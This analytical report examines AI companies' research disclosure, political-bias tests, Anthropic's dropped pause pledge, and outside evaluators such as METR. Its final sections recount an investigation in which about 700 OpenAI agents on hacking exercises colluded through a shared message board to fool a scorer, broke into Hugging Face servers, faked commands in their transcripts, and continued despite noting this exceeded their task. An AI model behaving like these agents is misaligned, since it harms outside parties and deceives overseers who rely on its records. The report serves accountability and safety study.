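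Soon afterward Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who later that fall defended OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, argued in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. He wanted the company to take responsibility for outcomes. His argument has some merit, since a company that forecasts mass layoffs from its own product and offers no help looks callous. But if researchers have to wait for a solution before they publish a problem, they may never publish on job losses, a problem no single company can solve.

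OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the group's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. That reply is about the amount of research and doesn't address Cunningham's complaint about how free it is. OpenAI does bring in outside professors part-time to "lead their own work", according to its page for research collaborators. Like Anton Korinek at Anthropic, they have university jobs to fall back on.

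These accounts do not identify a particular study that OpenAI stopped. The group did publish, and Cunningham co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT. He now works at METR on measuring AI capabilities, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, so his departure probably took an experienced economist away from research on jobs. Fear of lawsuits explains less here than at Meta, because workers can rarely sue an AI company over a forecast. But OpenAI could have worried that customers or lawmakers would react badly to one.

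### What companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The researchers used a keyword search and then an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a model to sort those into eight categories. They split credit for a paper among the institutions whose people wrote it.

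The companies focused on testing models and on alignment, or getting a model to behave as people intend. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects in which AI could do harm once in use. The table shows how many papers they found, adjusted for shared authorship.

| Subject | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
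| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False or inaccurate answers | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictiveness | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

A company that found its chatbot ranks Black-sounding names lower would have very little published research from other companies to compare that result with. The companies came closest to matching the universities in published research on false answers. That fits a commercial explanation, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell, while one that flatters its users less may not be.

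But universities neglected these subjects too. By the researchers' count, the eight subjects made up 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies'. Professors don't sell chatbots, so something besides commercial interest must be holding them back. The obvious explanation is lack of data, since companies keep the usage records. Company funding could be another. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of the AI faculty had at some point taken funding from big technology companies or worked for them.

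The 4% figure is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including many that have nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues give two adjusted totals for those papers, 1,527 and 1,272, and the lower one would make the share about 5%. They left out system cards, the reports in which companies publish many of their risk evaluations, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. Their keyword search would miss a study of lonely chatbot users that didn't use words like "addictive" or "persuasive". Most important, a count of published papers can't distinguish research a company never did from research it finished but didn't publish.

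Google may be holding back research for reasons unrelated to harm. Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that it may be withholding papers to keep ideas from competitors. But Microsoft and three of the universities also published less, so the database may just have been slow to add recent papers.

The count ended about two months after Trump took office, so his administration can't have caused the neglect. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of people preoccupied with human extinction, who treat the model itself as the danger and overlook how businesses use it. They did not test either explanation. If the second is right, some researchers ignore everyday harm because they think other risks are worse, without pressure from anyone.

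Their proposed remedy for the disclosure problem would require companies running high-risk AI to give approved researchers privacy-protected records of how their systems behave. In return, the law would shield the companies from some liability. The proposal is modeled on the suspicious activity reports that American banks must file when they detect possible crime. A bank that files in good faith is protected from civil lawsuits over the report, and the report stays confidential.

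Banks don't usually cause the crimes they report, whereas an AI company would be reporting harm caused by its own product. If the shield covered the harm as well as the act of reporting it, the family that sued OpenAI might have had no case. If the reports stayed confidential, the public might never have heard of the 377 messages. A narrower shield could stop plaintiffs from using the existence of a study as proof of bad faith while still letting them sue over the injury. Companies would find that less attractive, because plaintiffs could still use the study to help prove the injury.

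## Have AI companies changed what they measure and say under political pressure?

The effect of political pressure is easier to judge when a company announces a change on a known date and explains it. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of whether their chatbots lean left or right. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not make a powerful new model safe enough. Trump's officials had reason to welcome both changes, but each also has other possible causes. In September 2026, however, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, which Trump did not want.

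### How Anthropic tests for political slant

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that the company released on November 13 of that year. Anthropic said it wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and it defined fairness as treating opposing views with equal depth and engagement. The test works as follows:

1. Anthropic writes two requests on the same disputed topic, one from each side. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, strengthens health care, and the other is to argue that it weakens it.
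2. The chatbot answers each request once, with no follow-up questions.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the grader and judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. A chatbot that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.
4. The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing arguments and whether the chatbot refused the request.

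Anthropic tested models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Some requests were for persuasive essays, others for stories, jokes or an assessment of the evidence. The table gives the scores and shows whether Anthropic tested each model with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation.

| Model | Company | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
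|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

The top four scores are too close to rank, as Anthropic acknowledged. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged merit in the opposing view in 46% of its answers, compared with 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok and 31% for Llama. Anthropic first reported 28% for Sonnet and corrected the figure eleven days later. Llama refused 9% of requests, more than any other model.

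### What the scores can and can't show

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's own answers, which invites suspicion of bias, though two rivals scored higher than Claude. Anthropic published its requests and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. It also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers. Claude and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

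The graders differed most over Llama. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only noted that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude failed such pairs. So Llama's low score may partly reflect vague answers rather than slanted ones. The choice of grader matters for companies under political attack because the easiest way to avoid being accused of bias is to train a chatbot to say very little.

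The comparison between companies is also uneven. Claude ran with instructions to be balanced on politics, while GPT-5 ran without any. Anthropic said it used other companies' system prompts where they were public, and that such prompts can noticeably change the results. GPT-5 might have scored higher if tested the way people normally use it.

A chatbot with a perfect score could write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage and still favor the increase whenever a user asked it to choose. Quizzes like those Brookings used can detect that kind of lean, so Anthropic's 95% score and Brookings's left-leaning result could both be right. Both Anthropic and Brookings tested only short exchanges.

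A more serious problem is that nobody checks the answers for accuracy. On a topic where the evidence strongly favors one side, an honest chatbot would give a better-supported answer to one request than to the other, and it could lose points for that. Anthropic separately tells Claude to be accurate on every topic. But a company that trained its model only to raise its score could teach it to make weak arguments look as strong as good ones. The "woke AI" order requires vendors' models to be both truthful and neutral, and a high score on this test is evidence only of neutrality.

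There is still a good case for the test, since it covers the kinds of requests people make and the complaint behind it had support outside the White House. Harrison (2025) reported on a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular chatbots' answers. Many of the models gave more neutral answers when instructed to, and more users trusted those answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported Anthropic's admission that there is no agreed definition of political bias. That is a reason to publish the method, as Anthropic did, so that critics can argue about specific choices.

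### OpenAI's test

OpenAI had released its own test five weeks earlier. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks how the border affects security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The angriest conservative version says that the country "is being invaded" and asks why the government doesn't send the military.

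Anthropic compares two answers, whereas OpenAI judges each answer by itself. OpenAI uses a version of GPT-5 to check for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's anger, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

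OpenAI found that angry liberal questions biased its models' answers more than angry conservative ones did. It published this result even though it gives some support to the administration's complaint. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers would be higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 touched on politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones.

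OpenAI's evaluation of political bias compared only its own models. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that OpenAI's aim differs from the objectivity it advertises. Three of the five faults OpenAI measured concern the chatbot's manner toward the user or its habit of voicing opinions, so a chatbot could avoid all three and still get facts wrong.

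### Did the White House cause the tests?

Both companies said they wanted users to trust their chatbots. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* offered another explanation: that Anthropic's test was probably a response to the Trump administration's rule against "woke" chatbots, and that OpenAI was also steering GPT-5 to meet the government's demands. The timing fits this explanation. Trump signed the order in July 2025, OpenAI published its test in October, and Anthropic published its test in November, a month after Amodei publicly defended the company against Sacks's charge of making "woke AI".

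Other dates fit the companies' account better. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, when Biden was president, and has reported on political bias in each new model since February 2025, five months before the order. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) also linked the test to pressure from the White House, but Fortune, which published the article, then corrected it because it had misstated when and why the training began.

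The Decoder's evidence was a phrase from Claude's training about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". In Anthropic's post, the sentence continues "alongside more progressive viewpoints", which makes it much less of a concession to conservatives. Anthropic lists the sentence among traits it has used since early 2024, but it also says it regularly revises them, so outsiders can't tell when it wrote this one.

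Political pressure is probably a better explanation for the publicity Anthropic gave its political bias tests than for the tests themselves. Anthropic had been testing by hand, and in the fall of 2025 it automated the test, ranked its rivals and added instructions on political balance to Claude's system prompt. A company under attack for bias would want such a ranking, as well as results it could give to federal buyers. Four weeks later, the White House budget office suggested that agencies compare answers to paired political questions.

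Dated drafts of the training traits would help settle the question. The government's guidance on the order ends in December 2027, which will also help. If the companies still publish these tests once agencies can no longer ask for the results, they probably value the tests for other reasons.

Extra testing for political slant does no harm in itself, but to make room for it companies may do less research on discrimination, such as testing whether a hiring chatbot ranks Black-sounding names lower. Strauss and colleagues' count of company papers ended in March 2025, before the order. A new count of papers since then could show whether discrimination research shrank as political testing grew.

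### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promised stricter safeguards as models crossed them. Anthropic also promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 on February 24, 2026.

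According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But it turned some stronger future measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the industry. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

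Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others of the danger. The "anti-regulatory political climate" meant that the government was not going to impose binding rules on its rivals. And no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

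Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old rules gave a company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a costly pause. He acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that people could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause no matter what rivals did.

Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum over Claude on the same day that Anthropic changed its safety rules. The timing alone might suggest another explanation, that the Pentagon pressured Anthropic into weakening them.

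The evidence that political pressure led Anthropic to weaken its pledge to pause is poor. Hegseth's demand concerned how the military could use Claude, not when Anthropic should pause, and Anthropic refused it two days later. The pledge had also been weakening for some time. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", while the next version let it do so if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that version took effect on October 15, 2024, three weeks before Trump won the election.

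Anthropic also removed cyberattacks from the list of abilities that the policy keeps under review. The administration counts cyberattacks among the AI risks it takes seriously, so a company trying to please it would have been more likely to keep them. Anthropic did not explain the removal, which now looks like a mistake because break-ins by AI agents became the industry's biggest safety problem a few months later.

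By Anthropic's own account, politics did affect its policy, because the government failed to act. Anthropic had hoped that its voluntary rules would become law for everyone, but Congress passed no such law. Campaign money from opponents of regulation may have helped prevent one. If so, political pressure on lawmakers affected Anthropic's policy without anyone threatening the company.

In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suspected a financial motive, pointing out that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public. Another said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as a firm commitment more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was giving up on hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself.

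Competition is the best-supported explanation, since both Anthropic and its critics mention it. They disagree about whether Anthropic would accept a pause if its rivals had to pause too. Williams and Freund, whose opinion of the new policy improved as they studied it, argued that a company in this position should push much harder for regulation. How Anthropic acts when Congress considers a binding law will therefore be better evidence of its motive than what it wrote in February.

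### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Other companies have also moved closer to the administration's language or positions, but they often had commercial reasons to do so. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a tool whose tone users can adjust without changing the facts, and says it held feedback sessions with civil society groups across the political spectrum. The title would appeal both to officials who accuse AI companies of censorship and to customers who are tired of lectures from a chatbot. Separating political from commercial motives would require knowing which complaints led OpenAI to change an answer, and who made them.

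Donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to Trump's political operation and to Leading the Future are stronger evidence of an effort to win political favor. But the couple gave the money personally, and fewer rules would benefit OpenAI under any president.

Public attacks, a form of political pressure, hastened Google's suspension of Gemini's image feature in February 2024. But Biden was president, and the critics had found a real fault, which gave Google a good reason to act even if some of them were also pursuing a political grievance.

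Meta signed the letter calling for wider use of AI models that anyone can download. Many of Trump's allies hold the same view, but Meta has released such models itself, so it needed no political pressure to sign. Its reported limits on sensitive research date from 2021. Neither the letter nor the limits are good evidence that the Trump administration changed Meta's behavior.

Political pressure is easier to identify when officials want a company to do something that would cost it money or contradict what its leaders have said. Anthropic faced that situation in September 2026.

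### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for companies to make AI models more capable at a slower rate. He argued that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could let the technology advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also argued that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

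Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Amodei had said that some forms of cooperation would need the government's help because of competition law, but Altman saw no need to wait for that. Musk, once a vocal critic of Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the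 idea, although Nadella insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI. Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leaders also rejected it. The heads of several leading companies had publicly endorsed a slowdown that the president opposed, while the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic from its work. This is strong evidence that the administration had not frightened them into silence about safety.

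Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, suspected self-interest in Anthropic's call for everyone to slow down, noting that the company was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public. He granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but objected to letting the industry police itself. His argument is a good reason to doubt that remedy, but it doesn't suggest that government pressure had softened what Amodei said.

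OpenAI and Anthropic had also admitted that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI could hardly have hidden its incident, because Hugging Face knew about the attack. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which had published an account of them. Anthropic's admission is better evidence of openness, provided that the victims had not already noticed the break-ins. Both companies received subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission within weeks of the essay. Their next disclosures will show whether the subpoenas made them more cautious about what they disclose.

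On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside the companies
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor
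- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A year earlier, Trump had ordered his administration to fight state AI laws, so Amodei was again contradicting the president.

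The political risk was smaller by then. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Democrats would control both houses of Congress from January. Anthropic had also completed its share sale eleven days before the essay appeared, so Amodei was no longer trying to attract buyers. He announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, which could hurt the new shareholders. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the company had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems and would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to improve later ones.

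Anthropic delayed its own model and then asked Congress for binding thresholds, which suggests that it did not drop its pledge in February only to please the government or only to keep up with competitors. But the delay was only six weeks, and Anthropic chose its length. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Some Democrats thought they were too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

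The opening list of risks in Amodei's September essay covers loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but not discrimination or misinformation, which the administration calls "woke" and the federal testing center dropped. Amodei may have left them out because a slowdown would do little about them. Still, his essays show that companies will defy the president over catastrophic risks, but they aren't evidence that a company would defend a study of racial bias as loudly.

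### Can one company measure the risks and campaign about them?

Leicht argued in late 2025 that Anthropic was trying to be a neutral authority on what AI is doing, an advocate for particular laws, and a rebel against an industry moving closer to Trump. He thought each role was useful but that combining them would ruin Anthropic's standing as a neutral authority. AI companies see incidents and usage records that nobody else can, so a trusted company could warn the public after a near miss, before something worse happened. People are much less likely to believe a warning from a company that also wants a law passed.

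Leicht feared that the problem would grow. If opponents discount Anthropic's findings, Anthropic has a reason to publish more alarming ones, which opponents then discount too. This can happen whether or not Anthropic exaggerates, because opponents can't easily check. He advised the company to keep publishing its research and cut back on political positioning. He also guessed that Anthropic might give money to Public First, and the company later funded a related group.

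Events have partly proved him right. Sacks responded to the September essay by questioning Amodei's motives, and other critics described Coxon's resignation as an Anthropic operation. But Altman and Musk, who compete with Anthropic and had little reason to flatter it, accepted the warning. They may have done so partly because the warning rested on an attack that Hugging Face had also disclosed and that METR and Redwood Research had investigated, so the evidence did not depend on Anthropic's reputation.

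If Anthropic followed Leicht's advice and said less about policy because officials had attacked it, that would itself be a chilling effect, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a sensible decision to protect the company's credibility. Leicht would probably answer that a company can stop campaigning and still publish its findings. That is true in principle, but a company often learns what to recommend from its research. If Anthropic discovered that its agents could escape from a test environment, it would be strange to publish the discovery and refuse to say what anyone should do about it.

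Leicht also mentions that a company wanting to keep campaigning could go on publishing its findings but encourage organizations with a better claim to neutrality to verify them.

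## Can outside evaluators be independent of both companies and government?

Leicht wanted neutral organizations to verify Anthropic's findings, which assumes that such organizations exist. The best-known candidate is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Its critics place it in Anthropic's circle. Product managers can't cancel its studies and cabinet secretaries can't dismiss its president. But METR needs a company's permission to see anything the public can't, and it needs donors to pay its staff.

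### How an evaluation starts and ends

Most evaluations begin with a company's consent. METR's home page, *Featured Research*, lists 22 assessments since March 2023, 19 marked "Partnership" and three marked "No company involvement". Those three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, like those the federal testing center has evaluated.

A company that agrees to an outside evaluation decides how much to show the evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It then sent each company a private report, and the company could approve which non-public evidence METR published, as METR explained when it released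 the findings.

The companies' approval did not prevent METR from concluding that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. A company that could veto conclusions would probably have vetoed that one. A company's power over evidence still matters, because readers may have to accept a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it.

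METR keeps much of this work secret even from its own staff. It sorts information into six levels, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use a codename for it. Companies have reason to insist on this secrecy. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive. But it also means that if a company stopped an evaluation partway through, outsiders might never learn it had begun.

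In METR's early years, a developer that disliked a result could easily stop inviting METR to run tests. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its first tests as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal access commitments from companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept inviting it. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, shows that it reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November 2026 and spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring systems.

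### Who pays METR

METR refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations from employees of frontier developers and donations made at their direction. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organization), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly seven times the federal testing center's yearly budget.

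Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation funds METR with Anthropic shares. METR's page names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but its list of supporters ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which combine money from several donors, so it does not rule out his claim. The rule, as METR summarizes it, depends on whether a donor works for an AI company and does not mention donors who own a large stake in Anthropic but work elsewhere.

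METR could easily reduce the suspicion by publishing how much each donor gave, because its list now gives names without amounts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, publishes the date and amount of donations of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* includes $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Readers who distrust that donor can use the figure to decide how much to discount Epoch AI's work, but they can't do the same for METR.

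Comparing METR's similar tests at different companies is a better way to check for bias than looking at its donors, and its work allows a rough comparison. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. That fall, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same kind of exercise at OpenAI. METR announced that its testers had found new vulnerabilities at both companies. The flaws may have differed in severity, so this doesn't prove that METR was equally hard on both, but it isn't what one would expect from a group working on Anthropic's behalf.

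A less noticed problem is that METR helps check safety policies it helped inspire. It developed an early version of the idea that a company should strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers later adopted policies based on that idea, and METR has advised companies on writing them. Financial auditors face limits on auditing work they have advised on, because people rarely look hard for faults in their own advice. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it can't remove, but readers would also need to know which companies it has advised.

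METR receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European Union's AI Office provides a small part of its income. It names no American agency among its funders, so the Trump administration can't cut its budget the way it could cut the federal center's. Officials have more influence over the companies that give METR access. If the FTC made those companies liable for tests that go wrong, they might run fewer tests for METR to examine.

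### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data proving it had got in. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

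OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyze what happened next, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The result was Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26. They reconstructed the attack in this order:

1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that all of them could reach. One agent started the main message board on July 8.
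2. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, the logs of everything they did, and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.
3. They organized projects to fool the scorer. Some agents agreed to ruin their own runs so that others could learn from the result.
4. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day another method, a malicious dataset, gave agents a way into the company's servers. Most were looking for clues about how the scorer worked.
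5. Most of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face had cut off the rest by July 13.

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The check they were trying to beat did not exist, because OpenAI had not set up ExploitGym to read the transcripts. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags on the first day.

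Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then continued. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent faked part of the record by appearing to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The faking matters to every evaluator because transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did.

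### What OpenAI let them see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked in OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, starting on the evening of July 29. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected, then about 200 more. They received the complete message board late on the last day.

On August 3, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer because assembling the data would take too long. On a second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing by picking 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and looking for the agents that had sent them. They found only three of those agents in their transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger check and concluded that the selected transcripts held roughly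 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. A simple keyword search had selected the transcripts, so nobody at OpenAI had to judge which ones were relevant. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and traced 99 to the agents that sent them. This was a good check, because if OpenAI had withheld an active agent's transcript, that agent's messages would have stayed on the board with no identifiable sender unless OpenAI had removed them too.

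The evaluators did not learn until their third visit that agents had succeeded in faking commands. If they had published earlier, they would have missed one of their three main findings. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it was not obliged to, and the public would otherwise have had a much weaker account from the same two organizations.

### What they could not check

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, June 26 to July 13. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. But OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and that they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators could not examine the earlier or later activity.

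They also could not query the main model. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI says it deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers after the incident. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody outside the company could rerun the exercise with one condition changed to see what had caused the behavior.

On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of questions for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log agents' misbehavior systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation. The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions on METR's list, and OpenAI requested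 the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behavior. The agreement left out METR's questions about whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behavior arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The seventh question could have been a way for OpenAI to shift blame to the test, but the answer was useful because anyone else running ExploitGym now knows that its impossible tasks push agents toward cheating. The omissions are more damaging, just as an airline would learn little about preventing the next crash if it let investigators describe the last one but not ask about the maintenance or the other near misses.

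Another weakness was that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words). The same model had run about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Readers of the report's online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked whether OpenAI had allowed the investigators to use a rival's model instead. A second model from another company would at least have missed different things.

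### Six drafts and a footnote

The investigators sent OpenAI six versions of their report between August 1 and August 21. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It let them quote the agents' raw reasoning only thirty times, although their private report contained more than a hundred excerpts, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's other comments. They did not see OpenAI's own report before both came out on the same day.

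The evaluators protected themselves by agreeing with OpenAI at the outset that they could publish the terms of their work, which is why outsiders know about the limits. They also stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. If they and OpenAI had been unable to agree on how to describe an important deletion, the statement would have disclosed that one existed. Other evaluators could easily do the same.

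Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that METR relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and agreeing on deletions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The researchers themselves acknowledged this chilling effect, which is very rare evidence. It came from a company's control over access, with no official involved. Its size is unknown because they did not say which judgment calls changed, and the changes could have been anything from a softer adjective to a dropped paragraph. Depositing the first draft with a third party, to be opened after a year, would let readers see what changed and would remind both sides of that during the editing.

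One reader commented that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", since OpenAI could refuse future access and stop providing free credits if it disliked what METR wrote. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice and that their work was much better than having only the company's version. Both points are right. The investigators used an estimated $400,000 in free credits over the six days. METR could have paid for the credits from the $71 million it had raised, but it could not have bought the transcripts.

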